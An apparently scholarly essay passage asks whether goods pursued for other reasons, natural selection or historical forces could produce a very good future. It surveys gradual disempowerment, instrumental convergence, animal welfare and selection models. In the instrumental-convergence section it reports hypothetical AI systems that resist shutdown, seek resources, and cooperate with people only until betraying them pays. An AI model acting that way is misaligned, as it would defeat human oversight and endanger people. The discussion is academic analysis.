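The first welfare theorem doesn't rule out either. Suppose Ben lives by selling his labour, and Ann buys a machine that does his job for less. She might end up with all 50 loaves and all 50 bottles while Ben has nothing. That outcome is efficient, because feeding Ben would leave Ann with less.

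*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, repeats the comparison with oil states and urges governments to act before they lose their reason to care about citizens. It wrongly lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis are far from destitute, but they have little say in how they are governed, so their disempowerment looks more relative than absolute.

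*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts the economic part of the argument. When workers no longer earn wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned wages themselves, people could tax them at more than half, or make so many copies that the wages fell to roughly the cost of running the machines. The paper accepts that most people could still lose nearly all their influence, because only a small fraction own much capital. But it finds it implausible that the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control too, when truthful AI advisers could warn them. It estimates that a world in which AI does as it is told and yet all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do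 as it is told.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also warn that taxing AI and sharing out the money would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Someone who lives on dividends or government payments has nothing to fall back on if those payments stop, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

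It makes little difference to the argument from wealth whether a few people keep control or nobody does. Smith's butcher feeds the town because the townspeople can pay him. If a few owners have nearly everything and need nobody else's work, self-interest gives them no reason to feed anyone else, and other people depend on the owners' goodwill.

People might not let things get that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out conflict. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and they show societies heading for disaster without serious opposition. He argues that how people interpret a technology can change what happens, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore set off a major upheaval before the AI arrives.

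This supports the case for self-interest, since people who fight for their jobs and votes are looking after themselves. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to win lasting protection while employers still needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth in the meantime to influence the law and public opinion.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025) about *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned whether a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. Aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, and few people now regard that as a tragedy. If AI systems have lives that matter, they could trade with one another for what they want, and the argument from self-interest might apply to them as well as it does to humans. Whether the outcome was good would then depend on whether those systems feel anything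 and whether what they want is good for them, and the companies that built them would have had little reason to ensure either.

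## Could goods pursued for other reasons add up to a very good future?

Besides good lives for themselves, people want to win wars, spread religions, build the tallest tower or outdo their neighbours. These aims need not be good, but anyone who pursues them has to learn how the world works and make complicated things. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects almost any plan to involve at least some of the following: knowledge, life, complex systems, feats of engineering and satisfied preferences. If some of these are good in themselves, they make the future better even when people want them only as a means.

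This requires less of people than the case for self-interest did. They only have to want something and be competent at getting it, and they needn't recognise a good life or even want one.

### Different goals, similar means

This proposal draws on research on AI risk, where the same idea is usually a reason to worry. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, since having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro called some of these tendencies "positive and good" and others "quite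 disturbing". His earlier paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity as tendencies of this kind. Creativity looks the most like a good in itself of the four.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his *instrumental convergence thesis*, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

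This list supports only part of Forethought's list. Better thinking and technology bring knowledge and engineering with them, but a machine that wanted only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, one of Bostrom's examples, would have no obvious use for forests or animals. Satisfying preferences is a different case, because it is part of getting anything one wants, not a means to it. Keeping one's goals unchanged could make the future worse, since people who fix their goals early can't replace them with better ones.

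Bostrom warns against relying on an agent to keep behaving well just because doing so is useful to it now. A machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people while that helps, then destroy them as soon as it expects that doing so will get it more digits.

People may not produce much of something even when it is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them, and that when they do, they don't always go to extremes. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but the hopeful argument has the same gap. Even if knowledge is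 useful, people may not seek as much of it as a mostly-great future requires.

It is also hard to predict *which* useful things people will seek. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models ignorance about an agent's final goals by treating them as random. Suppose one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another leads only to C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent will take the first door with a probability of two-thirds. This is why it is generally useful to keep options open. But if the second door leads to a choice between C and D, nobody can predict which door the agent will take without knowing what it wants. Tarsney proves that no means shared by most goals can be used to rank all the options an agent might face, though he thinks predictions are firmer for agents with a good chance of near-absolute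 power. Similarly, we might be able to predict that an ambitious civilisation will learn a great deal, but not whether it will learn the things most worth knowing.

### Bob's bookshelf

Forethought illustrates the problem of quantity with two readers, again called Alice and Bob. Alice wants to own as many books as possible for their own sake. Bob wants books because he finds it useful to be well read. Alice will end up with far more books, including many she will never open.

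An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose Bob wants knowledge only for its uses, the *n*th unit is worth 100/*n* to him, and each unit costs 1. The first unit is worth 100 to him, the second 50, and the hundredth 1, so he stops there. Alice values knowledge for itself and has a million to spend, so she might buy a million units, in which case Bob's total would be 0.01% of hers.

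Cheaper knowledge doesn't close the gap. At a price of *c* per unit, Bob stops at 100/*c* units, so he spends 100 in total whatever the price. If the price falls to 0.01, he buys 10,000 units, but Alice can buy 100 million.

How much value Bob misses depends on how the value of knowledge grows with the amount:

| How the value of knowledge grows | Value of 100 units, as a share of the value of a million |
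|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of the amount plus one | 33% |
| Towards a ceiling, halfway there at 100 units | 50% |
| Towards a ceiling, halfway there at 10 units | 91% |

Someone who thinks that a few important truths matter far more than all the rest could therefore be content with Bob's library.

A defender could add that there are many Bobs. Suppose a thousand groups share the million equally, and each needs completely different knowledge. Each buys 100 units, so together they have 100,000, or 10% of Alice's total. But the proposal assumes that different goals require the *same* means. The more the groups' needs overlap, the less they learn in total, and if their needs are identical, they all buy the same 100 units.

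Bostrom gives several reasons why someone who wants knowledge only for its uses might stop early. In formal models,

value of information = expected result of the best choice made with it − expected result of the best choice made without it.

Information is therefore worth nothing to Bob if it will never change a decision. The sand-counting machine has no reason to find out how the dinosaurs died. Someone with reliable expert advisers may not need to know much himself, and thinking uses resources. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

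But an agent that gathers information for the sake of another goal doesn't always stop early. Bostrom also imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check the count, and then to check those checks, as long as it had no better use for the resources. It would never run out of uses for information, but it would fill the universe with evidence about whether it had made 32 paperclips.

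### Goods that are useful for nothing else

Knowledge and engineering might not be the most valuable goods. If the best things are bliss, beauty or contemplation, people may need little or none of them to get other things done. Bostrom says we can't assume that a superintelligent machine would have scientific curiosity, concern for others or a taste for simple pleasures. It would need some information to carry out its plans, but it could carry them out without enjoying beauty or other pleasures.

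Rival theories of wellbeing all favour health and education today, while people still lack many useful things, but this agreement can be misleading. Forethought expects it to end once people have as many useful goods as they can use and spend the rest of their resources on what they value for its own sake.

On linear views, the share of resources that goes to valuable things limits how good the future can be. Suppose a civilisation puts 20% of its resources into knowledge and machinery, and the other 80% into a worthless final goal, such as giant statues of its founder. Even if its knowledge and machinery were the best possible use of resources, it could achieve at most 20% of the possible value.

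### Useful things that are bad in themselves

Some useful things make the world worse. Thorstad cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living human several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would misunderstand its instructions so badly. But the example also shows that anyone who counts knowledge as a good has to ask how people get it.

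Life is on Forethought's list of possible goods, and farmers have created vastly more of it to produce cheap food. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. One participant in a forum discussion of *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"* considers the assumption that future agents who don't care about the welfare of their "tools" will affect powerless beings only through side effects that are random on average. The participant expects these effects to be bad on average, because indifference to chickens has led to severe confinement, disease, breeding that causes chronic pain, and birds being boiled alive.

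Better technology could remove some of this suffering. A company that could grow the same meat without animals would no longer have to feed and house them. But someone who cares only about cost has no reason to choose a kinder method that costs slightly more. And on views that count good and bad separately, even a little remaining suffering could keep the future from being mostly great.

### Views on which useful goods might be enough

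The proposal is more plausible on moral views that place great value on what a powerful civilisation would produce anyway. Someone who values complexity for its own sake might be satisfied with almost any such civilisation, because its computers, factories and spacecraft would all be complex. But she would have to accept that a galaxy of unconscious machines calculating pi could be an extremely good outcome. Even then, she might be disappointed if she also cares about variety, because efficient builders tend to copy one good design many times, and each additional copy would add very little value.

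Anyone who values knowledge has to say which kind. If every truth counts, the machine on Boracay adds something valuable with each grain. If only deep truths count, such as the basic laws of nature, there may be a limited number of them, and any civilisation ambitious enough to cross the galaxy would probably need to discover most of them. This may be the best case for the proposal, because useful inquiry could then produce nearly all the knowledge that matters. But for the future to be mostly great on this view, deep knowledge has to outweigh almost everything else, so that even a civilisation that understood physics perfectly and kept billions of beings in misery would count as a good outcome.

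On views that value satisfied preferences, success at any goal has some value, even the sand counter's success if it has preferences that matter. But the greatest total might again come from minds whose preferences take few resources to satisfy, and people with other goals have no reason to create such minds.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a broader division. Some people think that a great future must be recognisably human in its values, and that a world run by AI successors might seem empty even if it contained a lot of moral reflection and nothing offensive. Others think that a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different beings in charge. He cites the writer Dan Faggella's idea of a "Worthy Successor" as one version of this second view. People who hold it have more reason to welcome strange minds that spread and learn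 for their own purposes, though they can still ask whether a particular successor is worthy.

Suppose someone assigns a combined chance of 5% to the views on which useful goods could be enough, and thinks ordinary ambition would have an even chance of success if one of them were true. The proposal then adds 2.5 percentage points to her estimated chance of a mostly-great future. Forethought concludes that useful goods may make the future very good in absolute terms, but that if the target is narrow, the link between what is useful and what is good is too weak to make the future mostly great.

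### People who love particular things

Bob is limited because he wants books only for their uses, but most people, like Alice, want some things for their own sake. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that evolution may have given people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but that they now enjoy exploring for its own sake. A machine that explored only to make more paperclips would divide its effort quite differently. Bostrom mentions people who don't much like children when they decide to have one, but correctly expect to love the child for its own sake.

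Suppose some people devote themselves to art, others to nature, others to relieving suffering, and nearly everyone to their own children. Between them, they might pursue most of what matters, even though none of them is trying to bring about whatever is best.

Such a patchwork avoids two of the problems with useful goods. People who love forests don't stop planting trees when they have enough timber, and people who love music will make it even if it has no other use. They also learn a lot about what they love. A curator who has spent forty years with old paintings probably looks after them better than someone who wants whatever is best and has only just concluded that this includes paintings.

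Different values can also be compatible. Forethought suggests that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society of very blissful, very wise beings. It calls such a combination a *hybrid good*. If producing bliss and wisdom together takes only slightly more resources than producing either alone, both groups get nearly everything they want.

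It would still be puzzling if people happened to love the things that matter. The match is easier to explain if what is good depends on what people care about, as subjectivists believe. Forethought agrees that on such views the gap between morality and what people already want is much smaller, but argues that people are then unlikely to agree on exactly what is good. If moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, Forethought expects most people to find the correct view very weird. In that case, there is less reason to think that anybody loves the right things.

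### What a patchwork leaves out

Some goods have few advocates or none. A few people defend the welfare of chickens, but far more want to eat them. Nobody can love a kind of experience that no mind has ever had, so if the best experiences are of that kind, a world full of people devoted to the things they love could miss them entirely.

The balance among goods may be wrong even if every good has a champion, because each champion's share depends on wealth and power and not on how much the good matters. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five goods and that their champions control 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all resources. Compare this with a world in which four champions have 25% each and the fifth good gets nothing:

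| How the goods combine | Five champions with unequal shares | Four equal champions and one good missing |
|---|---|---|
| Value is the product of the five shares | 28% of the best possible value | 0% |
| Value is the sum of the square roots of the shares | 94% | 89% |
| Values add up in proportion to resources, and one good is worth ten times as much per unit as each of the others | 15% to 46%, depending on who champions that good | 10% if that good is missing, 33% if another is |

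A patchwork of goods pursued for other reasons does very well if each good has diminishing returns and adds to the total separately. A rough balance is then good enough, and omitting one good loses only what that good would have added. Many people who think several different things matter may have something like this in mind. But if the goods multiply one another, omitting one reduces the total to zero. And if one good is far better than the rest, any division of resources among five goods is wasteful. Forethought points out that even people who agree on which goods matter could disagree about how to trade them off and how fast the returns diminish.

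New questions are even harder to settle well when people each pursue a different good. People may have to decide which digital minds can suffer, whether to cooperate with distant civilisations they can never contact, and how to act if their own world might be a computer simulation. A person who loves forests has no particular reason to look into these questions. Better advice may not help much. Forethought compares people who will reflect only within limits to politicians who choose advisers who roughly share their worldview, then ask how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. A forester could likewise ask a superintelligent adviser how to make forests healthier without ever asking whether the land had a better use.

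### Is anyone in the patchwork aiming?

Someone who would go on planting forests after learning of something better is aiming at a particular good, by the test used for Alice, who helped the poor. If everyone is like that and their separate efforts add up to a near-best future, that future will have come about without anyone aiming at the good. Real people are often harder to classify. Many doctors who want to relieve suffering would change jobs if they learned of a much better way to help. To that extent they are aiming at the good, at least within their own field.

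The difficult case is someone who looks for gaps in the whole patchwork. Suppose a foundation asks which important goods nobody is looking after and pays people to take them up. Those people may care only about their own causes, but if the foundation would change what it funds on learning that something else mattered more, it is aiming at the good, as the ship's owner was in picking the best island.

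Gaps can also close without anyone looking for them in this way. An ambitious young campaigner may pick a neglected cause because the popular ones already have famous leaders, and an artist may take up a new form for the same reason. Rivalry for fame spreads people across more goods than they would otherwise pursue. But it draws them to causes that can win attention, and people are likely to gain little fame from being the first to champion a good that is unknown or that seems ridiculous to everyone who has heard of it.

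## Could selection produce a very good future?

Selection can produce outcomes that nobody aimed at. Traits, values and institutions that last longer or grow faster than their rivals become common, and the evolution of flight shows how improbable the results can be. Selection might favour ways of living that are good for those who live them, so that the world fills with good lives. Or it might favour people who care about the distant future and try to make it good, so that they eventually gain control. Only the first route could produce a very good future without anyone aiming at it, because the people favoured in the second would be aiming at one, even though nobody arranged for them to gain control.

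### What selection did for animals

Evolution has been shaping animals for more than half a billion years, so their lives are good evidence on whether selection makes life go well. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) proposes a science of animals' happiness and suffering. He argues that some animals have feelings because they meet many different situations and have to choose how to respond. Pleasure and pain steer them towards choices that help them breed, while animals in simple surroundings can manage with fixed responses. This links selection to something good, since an animal that lives long enough to breed has probably had a fair amount of pleasure.

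Most animals don't live long. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster lays at least half a million. If their numbers are stable, each female will have on average one daughter that survives to breed. Nearly all the rest starve or are eaten, usually while very young. Ng thinks that animals in this position suffer more than they enjoy.

In one of his examples, each adult has ten young, of which three survive to breed. A survivor's life is worth +2 and the life of an animal that dies early is worth −1, so the ten lives total 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. If each adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. Families of five are better, but they only double the population each generation, while families of ten triple it. Starting from equal numbers, the animals with families of ten would outnumber the others by more than 3,000 to one after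 twenty generations.

Unlimited growth is unrealistic, but Ng finds a similar problem when food is limited. In a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect the number of animals once the population stabilises. The animals could therefore have fewer young and much better lives without their numbers falling. Selection won't produce this outcome, because the habits of animals that leave more surviving young than their neighbours will become more common.

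All this assumes that the young animals feel something, which is doubtful for oyster larvae. Failing to breed isn't always a misfortune either. The researcher Michelle Graham points out that most ants never breed, and that this alone doesn't show that they have bad lives.

### A corrected calculation

Ng also gave a mathematical argument that suffering outweighs enjoyment, but it contained a mistake. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, correct it. Suppose that *n* animals fail to breed for every one that succeeds. Strong feelings use up resources, and *f*(*c*) is the strength of feeling, good or bad, that an animal gets at a cost of *c*. Selection makes success feel as different from failure as a fixed budget *M* allows. If *a* is spent on the enjoyment of each success and *b* on the suffering of each failure, selection will

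maximise *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), subject to *a* + *n* × *b* = *M*

Suffering uses up more of the budget when failure is common, so at the best split *f*′(*b*) = *n* × *f*′(*a*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. If the curve flattens out as costs rise, and failures outnumber successes, each failure must hurt less than each success pleases. But there are *n* failures. Total suffering is greater than total enjoyment when *n* × *f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*), and substituting for *n* turns this into

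*f*(*b*) × *f*′(*b*) > *f*(*a*) × *f*′(*a*)

Each side is half the slope of *f*². Since *b* is smaller than *a*, the inequality is certain to hold if the *square* of *f* flattens out. Ng had assumed only that *f* itself does, which isn't enough. Three curves that all flatten out give completely different results when 100 animals fail for each one that succeeds:

| Strength of feeling at cost *c* | Suffering of one failure, compared with the enjoyment of one success | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
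|---|---|---|
| *c* to the power ¼ | 22% | 22 times as much |
| *c* to the power ½ | 1% | equal |
| *c* to the power ¾ | 0.0001% | a ten-thousandth as much |

Nobody knows which curve is right, or whether feelings use up an animal's resources in this way at all. Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic curve. With that curve, they find that a higher failure rate can make average welfare better or worse, and that animals with more intense feelings are more likely to suffer on balance.

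In a talk about the paper, Groff warns against reading the correction as good news. It removes an argument that suffering must dominate, but it doesn't show that enjoyment does, and it doesn't affect the simpler argument about early deaths. Some people have since reasoned that evolution would soften any suffering an animal can't avoid, because pain that can't change behaviour is a waste. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, rejects this reasoning. One reason to doubt it is that the thousands of fish that die young inherit the same pain system as their few siblings that live long enough to learn from it, and the system has to work for those few. Groff, whom Gloor quotes, also gives arguments of this kind "relatively low epistemic weight".

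After half a billion years of selection, it is still unclear whether the average animal's life is worth living. That is poor support for the idea that selection leads to nearly the best lives possible. The evidence has limits, though, because people may be able to plan, make agreements and redesign themselves, which animals can't do.

### Competition between societies

Farming spread through selection even though early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers grew numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Guive Assadi replies in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

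On the total view, farming may still have improved the world, because it allowed far more people to live. Selection tends to increase population, but it raises wellbeing only to the extent that happier people help a group grow, and there is no guarantee that they help much.

Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. He thinks fitness and goodness are probably related, because the world contains many good things and evolution produced much of the world, but he sees no reason to expect a perfect match. Competition could determine the future in two ways. Technology might stop advancing, so that the practices that work best at that level dominate indefinitely. Or competition might change what people want, so that even if they later gained control over the future, they would choose it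 using values that came from competition.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways selection could produce a bad future. In one, people have moved their minds onto computers and can replace parts of themselves with specialised programs that plan or calculate better. Those who replace more win business from those who replace less, until a highly sophisticated economy runs with nobody conscious in it. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose what made their lives worthwhile. Humour, dancing and art may have spread partly because they showed off health and talent to possible mates and allies. If easier ways to check a worker's quality existed, workers who did nothing but dull tasks without a break might outcompete everyone else.

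Bostrom offers these as possibilities, and it isn't known whether an unconscious mind could do everything a conscious one does with fewer resources. Ng's account of why feelings evolved suggests that consciousness has to be useful enough to justify the resources it uses. The human brain makes up 2 to 3% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy, so if consciousness had been useless, selection would probably have removed it. But engineers might one day find a way to get the same choices without it.

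The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) is more hopeful in *When does competition lead to recognisable values?*, arguing that competition need not end, as some fear, with a single ruthless type replacing everything else. Plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean for a very long time, yet there are a great many kinds. When one species becomes very common, others do well by specialising in countering it, which stops it from taking over. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. Millidge adds that human values came out of harsh competition, so competition can't always destroy everything worth valuing.

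That is right, but a world can be diverse without being good, and values we would recognise can still lead to a future far short of the best. Readers of the talk also objected that machines might form coalitions and keep their promises without including humans, or any being that can feel. One reader observed that companies already have reputations and honour contracts, but that a world with only companies in it would be dead.

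Another reader distinguished friends who care about each other from allies who cooperate because it benefits them. Humans seem to have evolved affection partly because it made them reliable partners in situations where their ancestors couldn't work out the long-run benefits of being reliable. An agent that could work them out would cooperate without affection, for as long as cooperation benefited it. So the history of human values may be a poor guide to competition among much better planners, because selection could produce cooperation among them without making them care about one another.

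One can also welcome whatever future selection produces. Robin Hanson, in *Earth: A Status Report*, accepts that his descendants will keep competing and that evolution will change their values as needed. Someone who shares this attitude may not want to stop an evolutionary future, but their acceptance doesn't make that future near-best unless winning is what makes values good. Anyone who believes that winning makes values good would also have to welcome Bostrom's unconscious economy if it won.

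### How competition might lose its grip

Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but make everyone worse off. Without one, countries might coordinate closely enough to do the same. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey managed this on a small scale in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and enforced the rules themselves. Even without coordination, defence might be so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. Before ocean-going ships, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans were safe from farmers in this way.

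If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of the three, its probability has a lower limit:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi scales the figure down because humanity might die out or lose power to AI systems first. With invented probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%, the lower limit is 21%. He concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future takes great confidence that at least one condition will hold. Being 80% sure of each condition in turn is enough to give that confidence, since it brings the limit down to 0.8%. But the probability of an evolutionary future could be higher than this limit, because a world government could have the power to restrain competition and never use it, or could collapse after a million years and leave its successors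 to compete for the rest of time.

The three conditions give people more room to choose, but none of them makes the future good, because what people do with that room depends on what they want. A world government could also become a permanent tyranny, and Assadi advises great caution about trying to create one.

### Patience

Christiano's hope that altruists will gain influence over time rests on an argument about selection. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources are useful for almost any long-term goal. Suppose you want to fill the universe with copies of yourself and I want to fill it with happy people. I will gather resources as you do and use my share later, because if I started making people happy now, you would take over all the stars. If we are equally good at planning and can each pass our goals on intact, selection won't favor your goals over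 mine.

Christiano suggests two reasons why this hasn't happened so far. First, animals don't plan for distant goals, so selection acts on drives, such as hunger, that lead them to multiply. Second, humans can plan, but they can't reliably pass on their goals. Parents may have children with different values, and an organisation that hopes to last for generations has to keep hiring, so its goals slowly drift towards those of the people available. If people could build machines that plan well and copy their goals exactly, both obstacles would disappear.

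Among such planners, selection would favour those who care most about the distant future. Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care how a country will be governed in a century use their influence on that, and let others win today's disputes. As an invented example, suppose patient people own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 3% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. They would own half of everything after about 470 years and more than 99% after a thousand.

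The last step is from patience to altruism. Most of people's selfish wishes concern their own lives, which end fairly soon. Once selection has removed short-term wishes, the remaining ones are mostly about the world after they die. Christiano expected these wishes to resemble people's stated moral views. After reflection and bargaining, he expected them to be only modestly worse than his own values, "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000".

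A factor of ten is large by the standard of a mostly-great future. If Christiano's own values were exactly right, a future with a tenth of the value that acting on them could achieve would fall far short of the 50% line.

Patience isn't quite the same as concern for others. A person who cares equally about people in every century might give her money to the poor today, which would shrink her share of the world's wealth. Selection favours altruists who invest now and give later, but it also favours anyone else who is willing to wait, including a dynasty that wants only to glorify its founder for ever.

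### Fanatics can be patient too

In a 2024 critique, Neil Crawford uses a standard model of selection to make this objection precise. If a group's share of the population is *x*, its growth rate is *r*, and the average growth rate of the whole population is *r̄*, its share changes according to the *replicator equation*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*r* − *r̄*)

A group's share of the population rises when the group grows faster than average, whether by having children or winning converts. If there are only two groups, then in each time step, such as a year or a decade, the ratio of the faster-growing group's size to the other's grows by a factor of *e* raised to the difference between their growth rates.

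In Crawford's model, long-term planners who roughly share Christiano's values start as 1% of the population. They grow at a rate of 1.1, while everyone else is short-sighted and grows at a rate of 1. His equation gives the planners 2% of the population after seven steps, not the 5% he reports. They need about 16.5 steps to reach 5% and about 46 to reach half. With a growth rate of 1.5, they reach 11% after five steps and 60% after ten, which matches his figures. In both cases, they eventually make up nearly the whole population.

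He then adds a group of fanatics, who also care intensely about the future but want something dreadful. They start at 0.2% and grow at a rate of 1.8, against 1.5 for the planners with good values and 1 for everybody else:

| Steps | Planners with good values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
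| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 0.005% |

The planners with good values increase their share of the population for eight steps. It peaks at 20%, when the fanatics already make up half, and then falls to almost nothing because the fanatics' growth rate is a fifth higher. If the fanatics had also grown at 1.5, there would still have been five planners with good values for every fanatic, as at the start, and these planners would have ended up with 83% of the population.

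Crawford doesn't claim that any group will keep such a lead, and gives an example that points the other way. Ten fanatical groups, each starting with 9.5% of the population, take turns growing at a rate of 2 and grow at 0.8 the rest of the time. The planners with good values start with 5% and always grow at 1.5, so at every step some fanatical group is growing faster than the planners. But each fanatical group averages 0.92, and after ten steps the planners have about 95% of the population. The outcome depends on average growth over a long period, so a movement that surges in a crisis and then collapses may lose to one that grows steadily.

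It is hard to say whether groups that care about everyone's welfare will grow faster on average than fanatical ones. Concern for everyone's welfare appeals to many people in peaceful and prosperous times, and people who have it may reason and cooperate better. But fanatics offer certainty and belonging to frightened people, and they are readier to silence opponents and seize power. People who worry about being wrong hesitate before doing anything irreversible. While they deliberate, a selfish politician who doesn't think past the next election might reshape institutions for centuries.

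Crawford admits that if the model's growth rates include every way of gaining influence, they determine the outcome, but nobody knows how to estimate them. His objection still holds, because it requires only that some patient group with bad values could grow fastest. Christiano's argument explains why short-sighted people might lose. For the future to be good, his argument also requires that good values are common among patient people at the start and that rivals with worse values don't grow faster.

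### Colonists who wait

Rivals might grow faster because they spend nothing on welfare. Carl Shulman examined this worry in 2012 by imagining two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want star systems full of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. If the Eudaimonians stopped at each star to build a happy society, the Locusts would leave them far behind.

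But the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies they can get to, and only then start creating happy lives. The only extra thing their probes have to carry is an instruction to turn to welfare at the end. A probe would already need a vast store of data to navigate and copy itself, so the instruction might add a billionth to the data. Since the data are a small part of the probe's mass, Shulman suggests the instruction would slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Chance differences, such as the distance to the next star, would matter far more.

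Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years can be reached, so the race ends before a tiny disadvantage matters. If the race went on forever, even a tiny disadvantage would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would be a trillion light years ahead and would have surrounded their rivals. Shulman also expects the instruction to survive the journey, because computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

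Hanson agreed in a comment that the plan could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another commenter worried that the probes themselves might suffer over billions of years of travel and fighting, and that the happiness of the societies at the end would have to make up for that suffering.

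Carlsmith takes up the same question in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025. He expects machines to outcompete humans as workers, but he doesn't think it follows that human values will lose. A parent who hires a guard to protect her children gets what she values without being any good at fighting, and people might similarly direct machines that compete for them. He separates two dangers. The first is that everybody wastes resources in a race they would all prefer to call off, in which case they can try to reach an agreement. The second is locusts, which are worse because they have nothing to gain from an agreement to slow down. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't copy them without destroying it.

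How much this matters depends on how large such advantages are and whether colonists can defend what they hold. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, so letting Locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. The same reader thought value could also be lost before any probe met a Locust, because a race to launch probes could favour people who didn't stop to reflect.

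If Shulman is right, caring about welfare puts the Eudaimonians at almost no disadvantage in the race, so selection needn't eliminate them, but it doesn't favour them either. They keep roughly the share they started with, and even an equal split with the Locusts would be, as Shulman says, about half as good as having everything. That is just at the threshold for a mostly-great future, and only if value is proportional to resources, the Eudaimonians put their half to the best possible use, and the Locusts' half contains no suffering.

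Carlsmith assumes that a good future requires people with good values to have some power, but admits this isn't obvious. Shulman's comparison doesn't test this assumption, because the Eudaimonians set out to create happy lives. Even if they aim only at a particular good, we would still need to explain why they picked the right one. And if nobody who launches probes cares about welfare, the probes will have no instruction to promote it when the race is over.

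## Does history tend towards the good without anyone intending it?

Selection leads to a good future only if the things that spread also happen to be good. Some philosophers have made a bolder claim, that history as a whole moves towards the good, and that even greed, vanity and war help to bring this about. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that people's quarrels would eventually lead them to live at peace under just laws, though few of them were aiming at this. He begins by observing that people marry for private reasons, yet the yearly number of marriages in a large country follows a regular pattern. He suggests that history might likewise have a direction that the people in it can't see.

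### Kant on rivalry and law

Kant's mechanism starts from a conflict between two inclinations, which he called "unsocial sociability". People want company, but each also wants everything his own way and expects the others to resist. Because they can neither stand their neighbours nor leave them, they compete for rank. Vanity, greed and the love of power then drive them to develop talents they would never have discovered if they had lived as contented shepherds.

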